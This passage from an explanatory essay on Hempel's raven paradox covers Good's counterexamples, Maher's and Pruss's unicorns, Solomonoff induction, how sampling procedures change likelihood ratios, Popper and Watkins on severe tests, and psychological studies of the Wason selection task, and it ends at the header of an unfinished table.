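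Limiting Nicod's condition to single objects does not remove the difficulty, because we can treat the ordered pair "Ann, then Bob" as a single object, and the hypothesis then has the form "all F are G". This pair is F and G, and it refutes the hypothesis only because the same facts guarantee that another object, the pair "Bob, then Ann", is F and not G.

Background knowledge can connect the colours of different ravens, though logic alone does not. *Confirmation Theory* (Maher 2005) gives a simple case. Suppose we know that if there are any ravens, at least one of them is not black. Finding a black raven then refutes H.

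### Good's two worlds

Background knowledge can also make a black raven evidence against H without refuting it. In the one-page note *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring*, Good (1967) imagined that we know we live in one of two worlds. His example used crows, but it works equally well with ravens.

| World | Black ravens | White ravens | Other birds | Probability of drawing a black raven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
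| H is true | 100 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 100/1,000,100, or about 0.0001 |
| H is false | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000/1,001,001, or about 0.001 |

Someone draws a bird at random from all the birds in our world, and it is a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the second world as in the first, so the likelihood ratio for H is about 0.1. If the two worlds were equally probable before the draw, the probability of H falls from 0.5 to about 0.09.

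Good explained the result by splitting the observation into two parts. Learning that the bird is a raven has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 0.1, because ravens are ten times as common in the second world. Learning that this raven is black has a ratio of 1,001/1,000, or 1.001, which supports H, but far too weakly to outweigh the first part. The example violates the standard Bayesian solution's assumption that the number of ravens does not depend on H.

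Good concluded that the first premise of the paradox is false, but his example does not show that the paradoxical conclusion is false. A bird that is not a raven is slightly more likely to be drawn in the first world, which has fewer birds in total, so drawing one supports H with a likelihood ratio of about 1.0009. If white doves are equally numerous in both worlds, drawing a white dove supports H and drawing a black raven counts against it.

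### Hempel's reply and the newborn

Hempel (1967), in *The White Shoe*, answered that Good had attacked a claim he did not hold. Nicod's condition, as Hempel understood it, covers only the report "this is a crow and is black", considered alone. Good's evidence also included the figures for the two worlds. Hempel thought it "undeniable" that the short report alone supports the hypothesis. He also thought it obvious that a longer report containing it can count against the hypothesis, since "this is a black crow, and that is a white crow" does.

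Fitelson separates several readings of Nicod's condition that the two sides in the dispute had confused. Good refuted the reading on which an instance confirms the hypothesis whatever we already know. Hempel defended the reading on which it does so when we know nothing. But Fitelson points out that Hempel's 1945 warning about tacit knowledge concerned facts about the object itself, such as that it is ice, not population statistics. Hempel's own satisfaction criterion could not yield Good's result either, because the report of a black raven still entails the restricted hypothesis when we add the figures for the two worlds.

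Good (1968) tried to meet Hempel's demand in a second note, *The White Shoe Qua Herring Is Pink*. He imagined an infinitely intelligent newborn baby who understands logic, English and probability but has not yet observed anything. Given a definition of a raven, the baby might think such creatures extremely unlikely to exist. In classical logic H is true if there are no ravens, so the baby would then think H extremely likely. But if ravens do exist, they could well have various colours, so discovering even a black one would make H less probable.

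For example, suppose the baby gives a probability of 0.01 to the existence of ravens. If they exist, there is a probability of 0.1 that all are black and 0.9 that half are. H is also true if there are no ravens, so its probability is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.991. The baby then sees a black raven, which rules out the possibility that there are no ravens. If a raven was equally likely to turn up whether all ravens or only half are black, the probability of H falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.18.

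With the same figures for colour, a black raven lowers the probability of H unless the baby starts out at least 91% sure that ravens exist. The result also depends on counting H as true when there are no ravens. If we add "and there are ravens" to H, a black raven raises its probability from 0.001 to 0.18. Hempel could not do this, because he had rejected existence clauses.

Hempel could still object that the baby's belief that ravens are unlikely to exist is itself a kind of information. Afshar and Sunehag (2013), in *On Nicod's Condition, Rules of Induction and the Raven Paradox*, point out that prior probabilities can play the same role as background knowledge, since being almost certain of a fact has nearly the same effect as knowing it. To exclude both, we would have to start from unbiased probabilities. The usual candidate assigns equal probability to every complete description of the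 world, which makes learning from experience impossible.

The toymaker's two boxes were a small world of this sort, where a black raven and a white dove raised the probability of H equally and neither gave any information about the other box. Nicod's condition holds from such a starting point, but only because each object found not to be a non-black raven rules out one possible counterexample. If black ravens are to be evidence about other ravens, we need a different starting point, and then the condition may fail.

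### Maher's unicorn

Good's example of the newborn was informal, and Fitelson judges it inconclusive because Good had no theory of what evidence supports when we know nothing. Maher, who did have such a theory, used Carnap's inductive logic to defend Nicod's condition in 1999 but had changed his mind by 2004. He worked with a class of probability functions that includes those Carnap proposed for two properties, and proved that under some of them an object that is F and G lowers the probability that all F are G when the only background is a logical truth. He says this happens for the reason Good gave.

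His informal illustration was the hypothesis that all unicorns are white. We are almost certain that there are no unicorns, so we should be almost certain that the hypothesis is true. If someone discovered a white unicorn, a unicorn of another colour would seem less incredible, and the hypothesis would become less probable. This example relies on what we know about unicorns, so only the formal proof answers Hempel's demand for a case without background knowledge.

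Pruss (2018), in *Yet another counterexample to Nicod's Principle*, later arrived independently at a similar example, "all unicorns are male". Finding a male unicorn would make it likely that there is a female one too. Pruss argues that our only reason for believing the hypothesis was that there are no unicorns, and the discovery removes that reason.

Fitelson thinks Maher's proof answered Hempel's challenge after nearly forty years, and that it also defeats Quine's version of the condition, which is limited to natural kinds. But most Bayesians doubt that logic alone can fix probabilities. They therefore reject the idea of support without any background knowledge, so they cannot accept Hempel's version of the condition either.

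### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used the theory of computation to propose another approach to starting from nothing, an idealised method of prediction now called Solomonoff induction. The learner considers every computer program that could have printed the observations so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so that simpler explanations count for more. When a new observation arrives, the learner discards the programs that predicted something else. No computer could carry this out exactly, but practical methods can approximate it.

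Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, applied the method to ravens. Each observation is one of the four kinds of object, and the learner's degree of belief in H is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that never print a non-black raven. In a simplified version of their opening example, nearly all the weight belongs to three programs:

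- Non-black non-ravens for ever: weight 1/2.
- Black ravens for ever: weight 1/4.
- One black raven, then non-black ravens for ever: weight 1/4.

The first two programs fit H, so the learner's belief in H starts at 75%. If the first object is a black raven, the learner discards the first program, and belief in H falls to 50%.

These weights were chosen to produce the drop, but Leike and Hutter proved that such drops do not depend on a special choice of programming language. For any sequence of observations that a program could generate, if it contains no non-black ravens and things other than black ravens keep turning up, there is a point at which replacing the next object with a black raven would lower belief in H. For instance, a learner who has seen only fire trucks for a very long time is almost certain of H, mostly because of simple programs that predict more fire trucks. A black raven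 eliminates all those programs at once, and programs that go on to print non-black ravens have a substantial share of the weight among those that survive.

The raven in this theorem does not actually turn up. For observations that do, the result depends on whether the weights are rescaled. With Solomonoff's original weights, belief in H falls infinitely often even if the learner sees only black ravens, because some programs get stuck and print nothing further. Until the next observation eliminates them, these programs count in favour of H, since they never print a non-black raven. If we rescale the weights to leave out the stuck programs, belief in H falls only finitely often in any sequence that fits H and that a program could generate. After the last fall, every observation raises it.

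Leike and Hutter left open what happens when the objects come up at random. Their example draws each object with equal chances from the three kinds that H allows, and whether a given observation supports H depends on the programming language or on which objects happen to be drawn. If H is true and a computable process generates the observations, the learner still becomes virtually certain of H in the long run.

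Leike and Hutter state that Solomonoff induction avoids the paradoxical conclusion because it violates Nicod's condition, but their theorem about rescaled weights suggests a more limited result. The theorem also covers an endless series of fire trucks, and it implies that from some point on, each further fire truck in that series raises belief in H. The violation blocks the general argument for the paradoxical conclusion, but the conclusion is still true in that series.

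### When the condition holds

Good splits the observation of a black raven into two steps, learning that the object is a raven and then learning that it is black. The second step has a likelihood ratio of 1/p, where p is the probability that a raven is black if H is false. So a black raven supports H if and only if the likelihood ratio for "this is a raven" is greater than p. If p is 0.5, a black raven supports H as long as ravens are more than half as common when H is true as when it is false. But if p is 0.95, it counts against H if ravens are just 6% rarer when H is true.

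Good and Maher think people accept Nicod's condition because they confuse it with the claim that H gains support when an object already known to be a raven turns out to be black. That claim follows from Broad's theorem, as long as neither H nor the raven's colour is certain beforehand.

Afshar and Sunehag suggest instead that the confusion is with reasoning by analogy. Seeing a black raven makes it more likely that the *next* raven is black, which is a weaker claim than that every raven is black. In the newborn's case, seeing a black raven raises the probability that a raven is black, given that there is one to look at, from 0.55 to about 0.59, although the probability of H falls from 0.991 to 0.18.

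They also found that Nicod's condition can conflict with a more basic rule of induction, that finding a property in one object should not make it less likely in another. The conflict arises when we already know how many objects have one of the two properties. Suppose a box holds one black toy bird and one white one, both from the same crate. It is equally likely that nine in ten birds of each colour in the crate were ravens or that only one in ten were. All the ravens in the box are black if the white bird is not a raven, which has a probability of 0.5. A bird taken out at random is a black raven. The crate was then probably the one full of ravens, so the white bird is a raven with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. The probability of the hypothesis drops from 0.5 to 0.18 because we expect birds from one crate to be alike.

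In an example from Leike and Hutter, you know nothing about ravens and have a friend who collects atypical objects. Seeing a black raven in her collection would hardly make you more confident that all ravens are black. If all ravens were black, a raven would have to be atypical in some other way to be in the collection. Finding a raven there is therefore evidence against H, and the fact that it is black need not offset that evidence.

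Most people ordinarily have no reason to think that ravens are rarer if they are all black, so they can reasonably count a black raven in favour of H. But the paradox needs Nicod's condition to hold for non-black things that are not ravens. For such a thing to support H, the likelihood ratio for "this is non-black" must be greater than the probability that a non-black thing is a non-raven if H is false, which was 8,995/9,000 in the world of 10,000 objects. A fire truck would therefore count against H if non-black things were rarer by more than one part in 1,800 when H is true, whereas a black raven in the same world would still support H even if ravens were almost half as common when H is true.

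## Does it matter how the object was found?

A raven in a collection of atypical objects is different evidence from a raven that flies past the window, because the collector chose what to keep. How a red fire truck was found matters too. The standard Bayesian solution assumes that someone drew the truck at random from all objects, while Hosiasson-Lindenbaum assumed that someone picked a non-black object and then found that it was not a raven. Most people come across fire trucks in neither way, and how they come across one can change its likelihood ratio.

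### Four ways to draw an object

Suppose a world contains 20 objects, four of which are ravens. Whether or not H is true, ten of the other sixteen are non-black, including a red toy fire truck, and six are black. If H is true, all four ravens are black. If H is false, two are black and two are white. Someone who knows all this, but not whether H is true, could examine an object in four ways.

| Procedure | Finding | Probability if H is true | Probability if H is false | Likelihood ratio |
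|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a raven and look at its colour | It is black | 4/4 | 2/4 | 2 |
| Draw a non-black thing and see whether it is a raven | It is not | 10/10 | 10/12 | 1.2 |
| Draw a non-raven and look at its colour | It is non-black | 10/16 | 10/16 | 1 |
| Draw anything and note its kind and colour | It is a non-black non-raven | 10/20 | 10/20 | 1 |

The first procedure can never produce the fire truck, but the other three can. When the person draws from the non-black things, drawing the truck raises the probability of H from 0.5 to about 0.55, because two of the twelve non-black things would be white ravens if H were false. When they draw from the non-ravens, drawing the truck leaves the probability unchanged, as with Hempel's experimenter and the ice.

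The last row is correct even though a random draw could have produced a white raven and didn't. As with the blank ticket in the raffle, we should use the full report, and there are ten non-black non-ravens in either case.

These ratios depend on the assumption that the non-ravens stay the same. Suppose instead that there are ten non-black things whether or not H is true, as the standard solution requires. If H is false, two of the ten are white ravens and eight are non-ravens, so there must be eight black non-ravens instead of six. Each class the person might draw from is then the same size whether or not H is true, so the ratio for the truck depends only on the number of non-black non-ravens. It is 10/8, or 1.25, under all three procedures that can produce the truck. The choice among these procedures therefore matters mainly to people who doubt the standard assumptions.

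### Ravens and shoes by post

In practice we often have to guess how an object was selected. Strevens (2012), in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, imagines a friend who mails you a black raven. If she picked a raven at random, the bird supports H. If she set out to send a black raven and could easily get one, you would have received one whether or not H was true, so the bird is not evidence for or against H. She might even be an ornithologist who agreed to send you a black raven only if she discovered a raven of another colour, in which case the bird counts heavily against H.

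Similarly, if your friend picked a non-black object at random and got a white shoe, the shoe supports H a tiny bit, because the object might have been a non-black raven. If she picked something at random from her closet, which has no ravens in it, the shoe gives H no support, because its colour depends only on what she keeps there. Strevens concludes that indoor ornithology doesn't provide even negligible support. He still accepts that a white shoe lying outdoors, where one might have met a raven, can support H very slightly.

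If you are unsure which method your friend used, you can average over the possibilities. Suppose you give equal probability to her picking a raven at random and to her setting out to send a black one, whether or not H is true. Suppose also that half of all ravens are black if H is false. The probability that she sends a black raven is then 1 if H is true and 0.75 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.33, between 2 for the first method and 1 for the second.

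### Von Wright's urn

Von Wright had linked an object's value as evidence to the risk that drawing it would refute the hypothesis. He imagined an urn full of balls and cubes, each either black or white. We have drawn white cubes, black cubes and black balls, and we begin to suspect that all the balls are black. A white ball would refute this hypothesis. If we reach in and feel a cube, we know that it can't refute the hypothesis, whatever its colour. If we feel a ball, the hypothesis is still at risk until we see that the ball is black. Von Wright thought that black balls, black cubes and white cubes all genuinely confirm the hypothesis here, though perhaps not equally, because each of them might have been a white ball.

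Whether drawing a cube supports the hypothesis depends on what we know about the urn. If we know that it holds 40 balls and 60 cubes, the probability of drawing a cube is 0.6 whatever colour the balls are, so a cube has a likelihood ratio of 1. If we know only that the maker tossed one coin for each object's shape and another for its colour, as the toymaker did for the birds in the boxes, drawing a cube raises the probability of the hypothesis, because it leaves one fewer object that could be a white ball. We risk drawing a white ball from either urn, but drawing a cube instead supports the hypothesis only with the second.

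Objects outside the urn could not have been white balls from the urn, and von Wright said they confirm the hypothesis only "by courtesy". He used the term "range of relevance" for the class of things that a generalisation is about. The wording "all ravens are black" does not settle this range. If H is about birds, a white swan genuinely supports it but a shoe does not. If H is about everything, the shoe supports it too, but von Wright thought this reading suits only beings who draw objects at random from the universe. When nobody specifies a range, he proposed taking the class named first, so that H is about ravens and its contrapositive is about non-black things.

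On this proposal, a black raven supports H, while a fire truck supports only the contrapositive. Von Wright denied that this violates the equivalence condition, because the two sentences express the same claim if they have the same range, but not otherwise.

### Blackness as a necessary condition

To show that only black ravens matter when H is about ravens, von Wright read H as the claim that blackness is a necessary condition of being a raven. He then asked how probable it is that a property picked at random from a list of candidates is a necessary condition. Suppose there are ten candidates, including being black, having feathers and weighing over a kilogram, and two of them are necessary. We examine a raven and find that it lacks three of the ten properties. Those three cannot be necessary, so we remove them from the list, and the probability of picking a necessary one rises from 2/10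 to 2/7.

A fire truck cannot change this figure, because a property drops out only when a raven lacks it. A lump of coal cannot change it either. But von Wright pointed out that we cannot dismiss an object as evidence just because it is black, since it may be a raven that lacks some of the other candidate properties. In his view, a black raven supports the hypothesis only if it eliminates a rival in this way.

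The argument excludes fire trucks because it starts from ravens and treats blackness as one of many properties they might all share. If we started instead from non-black things and looked for a property they all lack, fire trucks would eliminate rival hypotheses and black ravens would not. The result therefore depends on the chosen range of rivals, and Hempel had objected in 1945 that such choices are largely arbitrary.

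Von Wright's reasons for choosing a range often concern how we examine things. He remarked that if bird species were very hard to tell apart, H would be an interesting hypothesis about birds, since we would have to examine a bird carefully to learn whether it was a raven. But the range doesn't capture everything that matters about how an object was found. If someone asks an assistant for a cube from the urn, the object they receive is within the range of the hypothesis, but it could never have been a white ball.

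### Pawitan's three samples

In *A nonBayesian view of Hempel's paradox of the ravens*, the biostatistician Pawitan (2022) analyses the procedures using likelihoods, without prior probabilities. A likelihood is the probability of an observation under one possible make-up of the population, and the observation favours the make-ups under which it is more probable. Pawitan replaces H with "all old people are vaccinated", where "old" means at least 40. This is equivalent to "all unvaccinated people are young", so an unvaccinated young person corresponds to the red pencil. The example makes it easier to distinguish the ways of sampling because people's exact ages and vaccination records are not visible on the street.

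| Person picked at random from | Known beforehand | Does an unvaccinated young person support the hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole population | Nothing | No |
| The whole population | The share who are old | No |
| The whole population | The shares who are old and who are vaccinated | Yes |
| The young | Makes no difference | No |
| The unvaccinated | Makes no difference | Yes |

In the first row, the likelihood is the share of the population that is young and unvaccinated. This share could be large or small whether or not the old are vaccinated, so the observation gives no information about the old. Pawitan compares it to drawing one ball from a box with four colours, which does not reveal the proportions of the other three.

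In the third row, suppose we know that half the population is old and that 60% are vaccinated. The likelihood is highest if all of the unvaccinated 40% are young, which means that every old person is vaccinated. The standard Bayesian solution likewise fixes the numbers of ravens and of non-black things. Pawitan notes that Good wrote in 1960 that the conclusion did not depend on knowing these totals, and corrected this the next year in a note that attracted less attention.

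Pawitan thinks that sampling from the whole population is the most natural model for happening to see a red pencil. But people who walk past thousands of objects do not know what proportion of everything is black, so the pencil is irrelevant to the colour of ravens. Pawitan thinks this is why the paradox feels paradoxical.

Larger samples make the differences clearer. Suppose someone picks 10,000 people and finds that every one is young and unvaccinated. If they picked from the unvaccinated, this is strong evidence that the old are vaccinated. If they picked from the young, it is strong evidence that all young people are unvaccinated, which is a different claim. If they picked from the whole population, either there are hardly any old people or the sample was not random, and either way they have learned nothing about whether the old are vaccinated.

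Pawitan also considers a sample of 10,000 people, 5,000 old and 5,000 young, of whom 4,000 are unvaccinated. If all 4,000 are young, every old person in the sample is vaccinated. If only 3,999 are young, one old person is unvaccinated and the hypothesis is false, even though the other 3,999 unvaccinated people fit it.

Pawitan's "no" means that the observation does not favour one vaccination rate among the old over another. Someone with prior probabilities may still find that it supports the hypothesis. Suppose they regard every mixture of the four kinds of people as equally probable if the hypothesis is false, and every mixture of the three permitted kinds as equally probable if it is true. The average probability of observing an unvaccinated young person is then 1/3 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 4/3. The ratio is the same for a vaccinated old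 person and a vaccinated young person. But if their opinions about the old are independent of their opinions about everyone else, the ratio for an unvaccinated young person is 1. The support in the first case therefore comes from the choice of prior, and Pawitan criticises the standard solution for the same dependence.

### Tests that a hypothesis might fail

The philosopher Karl Popper had a simpler explanation for why so many harmless objects are worthless as evidence. In the 1930s he argued that science proceeds without induction. According to Norton's *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, Popper held that scientists propose theories, test their predictions against experience and discard the theories that fail. Only surviving severe tests, which are serious attempts to refute a theory, counts in its favour.

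In 1957 Popper's follower John Watkins applied Popper's view to the ravens in *Between Analytic and Empirical*. He argued that nobody would deny the equivalence condition, so one must give up either the claim that instances confirm a hypothesis or the claim that objects that are neither instances nor counterexamples are neutral. Hempel gave up the claim about neutral objects, while Watkins, with Popper, gave up the claim that instances confirm.

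His example is a visitor to a swannery who wants to know whether all swans are white. The visitor should ask the keeper whether he has ever seen a swan that was not white. Asking how many white swans he has seen is much less useful, because he could truthfully say hundreds of thousands and still have had a black one some years ago. The equivalence condition makes the second question even less useful, since the visitor might as well ask how many things the keeper has seen that were white or not swans. The keeper would say millions, even if the hypothesis was false. Watkins compared such evidence to the paper marks of the German inflation, which were plentiful and bought almost nothing.

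Watkins thought that a theory that counts every object that isn't a counterexample as support treats consistency with a hypothesis as if it were passing a test. He tried to prove this against Hempel's satisfaction criterion with pairs of conflicting reports. "This swan is white and this shoe is black" confirms H under the criterion, but so does "this swan is black and this shoe is white". Watkins found it outrageous that a mass of evidence and a mass of conflicting evidence should support H equally. He added that even two contradictory reports, such as "this swan is white" and "this swan is not white", would both confirm it.

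Hempel (1958) replied in *Empirical Statements And Falsifiability* that these two reports do not contradict each other. To have the effect Watkins described, they must mean "this is a swan and it is white" and "this is a swan and it is not white", and both are false of anything that is not a swan. Watkins conceded the point in *A Rejoinder To Professor Hempel's Reply* (1958), but held that it did not affect his argument about conflicting reports. He added that Hempel's theory lets any observation confirm a tautology, such as "all ravens are ravens", whereas on Popper's view observations cannot support a statement that no observation could refute.

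Probability theory partly supports Watkins. The probability of a hypothesis before a test is an average of its probabilities after the possible results, weighted by how likely each result is, so the results cannot all raise it. If we already know that a bird is a swan and only need to check its colour, "white" and "not white" cannot both support H, although both count as support under Hempel's criterion. But if we know nothing about the bird at first, "white swan" and "non-white swan" can both support H, because learning that the bird is a swan rules out its being a non-black raven.

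H. G. Alexander made a similar reply on Hempel's behalf in 1958. He argued that if we set aside all background knowledge, as Hempel asked, the closet might have contained a non-black raven, so finding a black shoe there is a failed attempt to refute H. Watkins answered that if we already know that an elephant is not a raven, or that a dinner jacket is black, examining it further could not refute H, so nothing we find out about it could support H.

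In *The Paradoxes of Confirmation by H. G. Alexander*, a review of the exchange, Kaplan (1967) thought the two sides were closer than they seemed. Watkins had not treated what we already know about the elephant as background knowledge, and Hempel had no way to express it. Kaplan suggested extending Hempel's theory to cover what a new report adds to an earlier one. If we already know that Edgar is black, we know that if he is a raven, he is black, so learning that he is a raven would add no support for H. This extension would also give Hempel the verdict he wanted about the ice.

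### Severe tests and likelihood ratios

If a hypothesis guarantees the result of a test, the test is severe exactly when the likelihood ratio is high, because both mean that the result was improbable if the hypothesis is false. In the world of 20 objects, looking at a raven's colour was therefore a more severe test of H than checking whether a non-black thing was a raven. Kaplan says that Joseph Agassi, another of Popper's followers, required good evidence to be probable if the hypothesis is true and improbable otherwise, but did not think this was enough.

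Popper's advice to test a hypothesis where it is most likely to fail also follows from the likelihood ratio. Strevens considers a rival to H under which ravens in France are black and those elsewhere are white. Black ravens in France are equally probable under either hypothesis, so they cannot help us choose between the two, however many we see, but one black raven from Asia would eliminate the rival.

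The two ideas lead to different conclusions when someone draws a *black* thing and checks whether it is a raven. No result could refute H, so for Watkins this is not a test. But in the small world, four of the ten black things are ravens if H is true, and two of the eight are ravens if H is false. The probability of drawing a raven is therefore 0.4 if H is true and 0.25 if it is false, so a raven supports H with a likelihood ratio of 1.6. Strevens uses a similar case, in which the friend sends a random black bird, to show that the Popperian requirement is too strict. Kaplan pointed out that such a draw can also support H under Popper's own formula for degrees of confirmation, and he suspected that Watkins and Agassi had misrepresented Popper.

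The draw cannot refute H, but it can lower its probability. The probability that a black thing turns out not to be a raven is 0.6 if H is true and 0.75 if H is false, a likelihood ratio of 0.8. Probabilistic support requires only that some possible result would have lowered the probability of the hypothesis, whereas Watkins required that some possible result would have refuted it.

The difference is larger for hypotheses that nothing could refute. One example in the exchange was "every substance is soluble in some solvent". Finding a solvent for a substance is an instance of this hypothesis, but failing to find one never refutes it, since one may be found later. Watkins concluded that the hypothesis is not empirical. Hempel replied that, under his definition, if observations can confirm a hypothesis, observations can also disconfirm it. Watkins answered that no number of failures would entail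 that a substance is insoluble. On a probabilistic account, however, a long, unsuccessful search can lower the probability of the hypothesis, so a successful search can raise it.

R. H. Vincent objected to Watkins in 1964 that a report of a black raven, a black non-raven or a non-black non-raven always results partly from a test of H, so requiring a test does not remove the paradox. Kaplan disagreed, because someone can check an object's species and ignore its colour. Even if H was tested and could have failed, the fire truck may give it no support overall. Suppose someone draws one of the 20 objects at random and first sees that it is non-black. There are ten such objects if H is true and twelve if it is false, so this observation has a likelihood ratio of 10/12 and counts against H. The object could still be a white raven, but they look again and see a fire truck, which has a ratio of 12/10.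 The two ratios multiply to 1, so the test only restores the support H lost when the object turned out not to be black.

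## Do people judge such evidence as the explanations assume?

Hempel and the Bayesians agree that people are wrong to think a red fire truck gives no support to the hypothesis that all ravens are black, but they explain the mistake differently. Hempel thought people were tacitly using their knowledge that a fire truck is not a raven, while Bayesians think people mistake a tiny amount of support for none. Both explanations are claims about how people think, but neither was based on experiments. Psychologists have since gathered relevant evidence, much of it from a card puzzle that the English psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966.

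### Wason's selection task

Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 2 and 7. The rule is that if either side of a card shows a vowel, the opposite side shows an even number. People choose the cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true. Only a card with a vowel and an odd number would break the rule. The A might have an odd number on its back and the 7 might have a vowel, so Wason's answer was to turn over those two. The K and the 2 fit the rule whatever is on their backs.

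The rule has the form "if P then Q", like "if something is a raven, then it is black", so each card corresponds to an object whose kind or colour we know, but not both. In *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, Oaksford and Chater (1994) pooled 34 versions of the task with 845 participants. The last column gives the share of participants who turned each card.

| Card | Part of the rule | Counterpart for H | Share who turned it |
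|---|---|---|---|
| A | P | a raven of unknown colour | 89% |
| K | not P | a non-raven of unknown colour | 16% |
| 2 | Q | a black thing of unknown kind | 62% |
| 7 | not Q | a non-black thing of unknown kind | 25% |

In an early set of results, 46% of people chose the A and the 2, 33% chose only the A, and 4% chose the A and the 7.

Most people don't turn over the 7, which would be like picking up something non-black to see whether it is a raven. If there is a K on the back, a person who turns it over has found the counterpart of a fire truck in the way Hosiasson-Lindenbaum described.

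This result is awkward for Hempel's explanation. In his chemical example, the K corresponds to the piece of ice and the 7 to the unidentified substance, whose analysis he expected everyone to accept as support. People had no tacit knowledge of what was on the back of the 7, yet they turned it only a little more often than the K. This is not decisive, because people were asked which cards were worth turning, not how much a finding supports the rule. Someone who ignored the 7 might still accept that a K on its back slightly supports the rule.

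Inattention does not fully explain the choice either. Oaksford and Chater cite experiments in which the experimenter pointed out that the 7 could falsify the rule, and most people still did not choose it. But people do check the "not Q" case when they are looking for rule-breakers. In Kris Kirby's experiment on a drinking-age rule, 91% checked the person drinking beer and 86% checked the 19-year-old.

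### Choosing the most informative card

Wason judged the choices by Popper's standard, that one should look for cases that could refute the rule. Oaksford and Chater instead treated the task as a choice of experiment. In their example, someone wonders whether eating tripe makes people sick. Questioning people who feel sick may be more useful than questioning people who feel well, because hardly anyone who feels well has eaten tripe, whether or not tripe is harmful.

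Their calculation compares the hypothesis that the rule holds without exception with the hypothesis that letters and numbers are unrelated. Suppose the four cards come from a pack of 100 in which vowels and even numbers are both rare.

| Cards in the pack | If the rule holds | If letters and numbers are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Vowel and even | 10 | 1 |
| Vowel and odd | 0 | 9 |
| Consonant and even | 9 | 9 |
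| Consonant and odd | 81 | 81 |

They measured uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit when the two hypotheses are equally probable and 0 when one of them is certain. The value of a card is the average amount by which turning it should reduce the uncertainty.

If the rule holds, 10 of the 19 even cards have a vowel, and if it doesn't, 1 of 10 does. The probability of finding a vowel behind the 2 is therefore about 0.31. A vowel would raise the probability of the rule from 0.5 to 0.84 and leave 0.63 bits of uncertainty. A consonant would lower it to 0.34 and leave 0.93 bits. The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.84 bits, so turning the 2 should remove about 0.16 of the original 1 bit.

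A vowel on the back of the 7 would refute the rule, but its probability is only 0.05. A consonant, the likely result, raises the rule's probability only to 0.53. Turning the 7 should therefore remove about 0.05 bits of uncertainty. Turning the A should remove 0.76 bits, and turning the K none, since 9 of the 90 consonant cards have even numbers under either hypothesis. This ranking of the cards matches how often people choose them.

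The order depends on how rare vowels and even numbers are. If half the cards had vowels and half the consonant cards were even, the 7 would be worth 0.31 bits and the 2 only 0.02, and Wason's answer would be the best one. Oaksford and Chater also reported average values of 0.76, 0.20, 0.09 and 0, but they averaged only over packs in which the 2 is more informative than the 7, so the 2 was bound to come out ahead.

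Rules containing "not" provide better evidence. When the rule is "if there is an A on one side, then there is not a 2 on the other", the 2 is the number card that could refute it. In the studies Oaksford and Chater pooled, an average of 14.8 people per study turned the refuting number card under such rules, compared with 6.3 under rules without "not". The psychologists Jonathan Evans and J. S. Lynch, who devised this version in 1973, thought that people simply turn the cards the rule mentions. Oaksford and Chater argue that "not a 2" covers many cards, so a 2 is comparatively rare and worth turning. On either explanation, people who ignore non-black things when testing "all ravens are black" might well look at white things when testing "no ravens are white".

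Their model also makes a random fire truck irrelevant. The pack has 81 cards with a consonant and an odd number whether or not the rule holds, so drawing such a card at random from the pack is equally likely either way, and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The model therefore explains why people neglect non-black things, and it does so without the disputed assumption that the number of non-black things does not depend on H.

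The psychologist Raymond Nickerson connected the task with the ravens in a 1996 paper, and he too concluded that people's usual choices could be an effective strategy. He valued a test by how far we should expect it to move the probability of the hypothesis, up or down. By this measure, in the earlier world of 10,000 objects, with 10 ravens, 1,000 black things and a prior probability of 0.5 for H, checking whether a black thing is a raven should move the probability by 0.0025 on average, and checking a non-black thing should move it by about 0.0003. Checking the black thing is therefore nine times as valuable, although it could never refute H.

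### Are even numbers rare?

One objection is that nobody has reason to think even numbers are rarer than odd ones. Vindrola and Crupi (2022), in *Bayesians Too Should Follow Wason*, argue that a reasonable person should expect about half the cards to be even. If half the pack is even whether or not the rule holds, and there are still ten vowels, the 2 is worth only about 0.01 bits, while the 7 is still worth 0.05. Vindrola and Crupi searched a grid of possible settings and found that the 7 was always worth more than the 2 when half the cards were even and vowels were in the minority. They also point out that Wason meant the rule to cover the four cards on the table, whereas Bayesians have nearly always applied it to a larger pack.

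The psychologist Donald Laming had earlier argued that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic, and Evans and the philosopher David Over had argued that the model used the wrong measure of information. Oaksford and Chater defended the model in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996) and a revised version in *Optimal data selection* (2003). On rarity, they answered that people carry over what they have learned from other rules, most of which are about uncommon things. They called the resulting choices adaptively rational, meaning well suited to the world in which people usually reason.

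Vindrola and Crupi reply that a habit can be useful in general and still produce mistakes. They compare it to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, though there may be good reasons why our eyes work this way. But they allow that rarity may be a sound assumption for the ravens. Preferring ravens and black things to non-black things could therefore be a mistake with the cards but good judgement with birds.

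Rarity is also only one possible cause of people's choices. *A summary of 16 theories of the selection task* covers many rival accounts, and Vindrola and Crupi think the psychology of the task is still unexplained.

### Judging the support directly

Experiments in which people judge how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis come closer to the paradox. In 2000 the American psychologists Craig McKenzie and Laurie Mikkelsen published one on what they called the psychological side of Hempel's paradox. As McKenzie describes it in *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, people considered hypotheses of the form "if P then Q" and judged which of two confirming observations gave stronger support, one with both P and Q or one with neither.

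Participants who judged abstract hypotheses about unfamiliar things tended to pick whichever observation the hypothesis mentioned. Others judged hypotheses about familiar things, some mentioning rare events and some common ones, and could use what they knew about how often each occurred. They tended to pick the observation that combined the rare events, whether or not the hypothesis mentioned them. So when a hypothesis mentioned common events, they tended to treat the case with neither event as the stronger evidence.

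McKenzie illustrates the principle with a weather forecaster in San Diego, where it rarely rains. A correct forecast of rain is more impressive than a correct forecast of sunshine, since anyone could get the sunny days right by guessing. *A Bayesian view of covariation assessment* (McKenzie and Mikkelsen, 2007) gives figures that show how large the difference can be. Suppose it rains on one day in ten and the forecaster predicts rain equally often.

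| Result | Days in 100 for a guesser | Days in 100 for a moderately skilled forecaster | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
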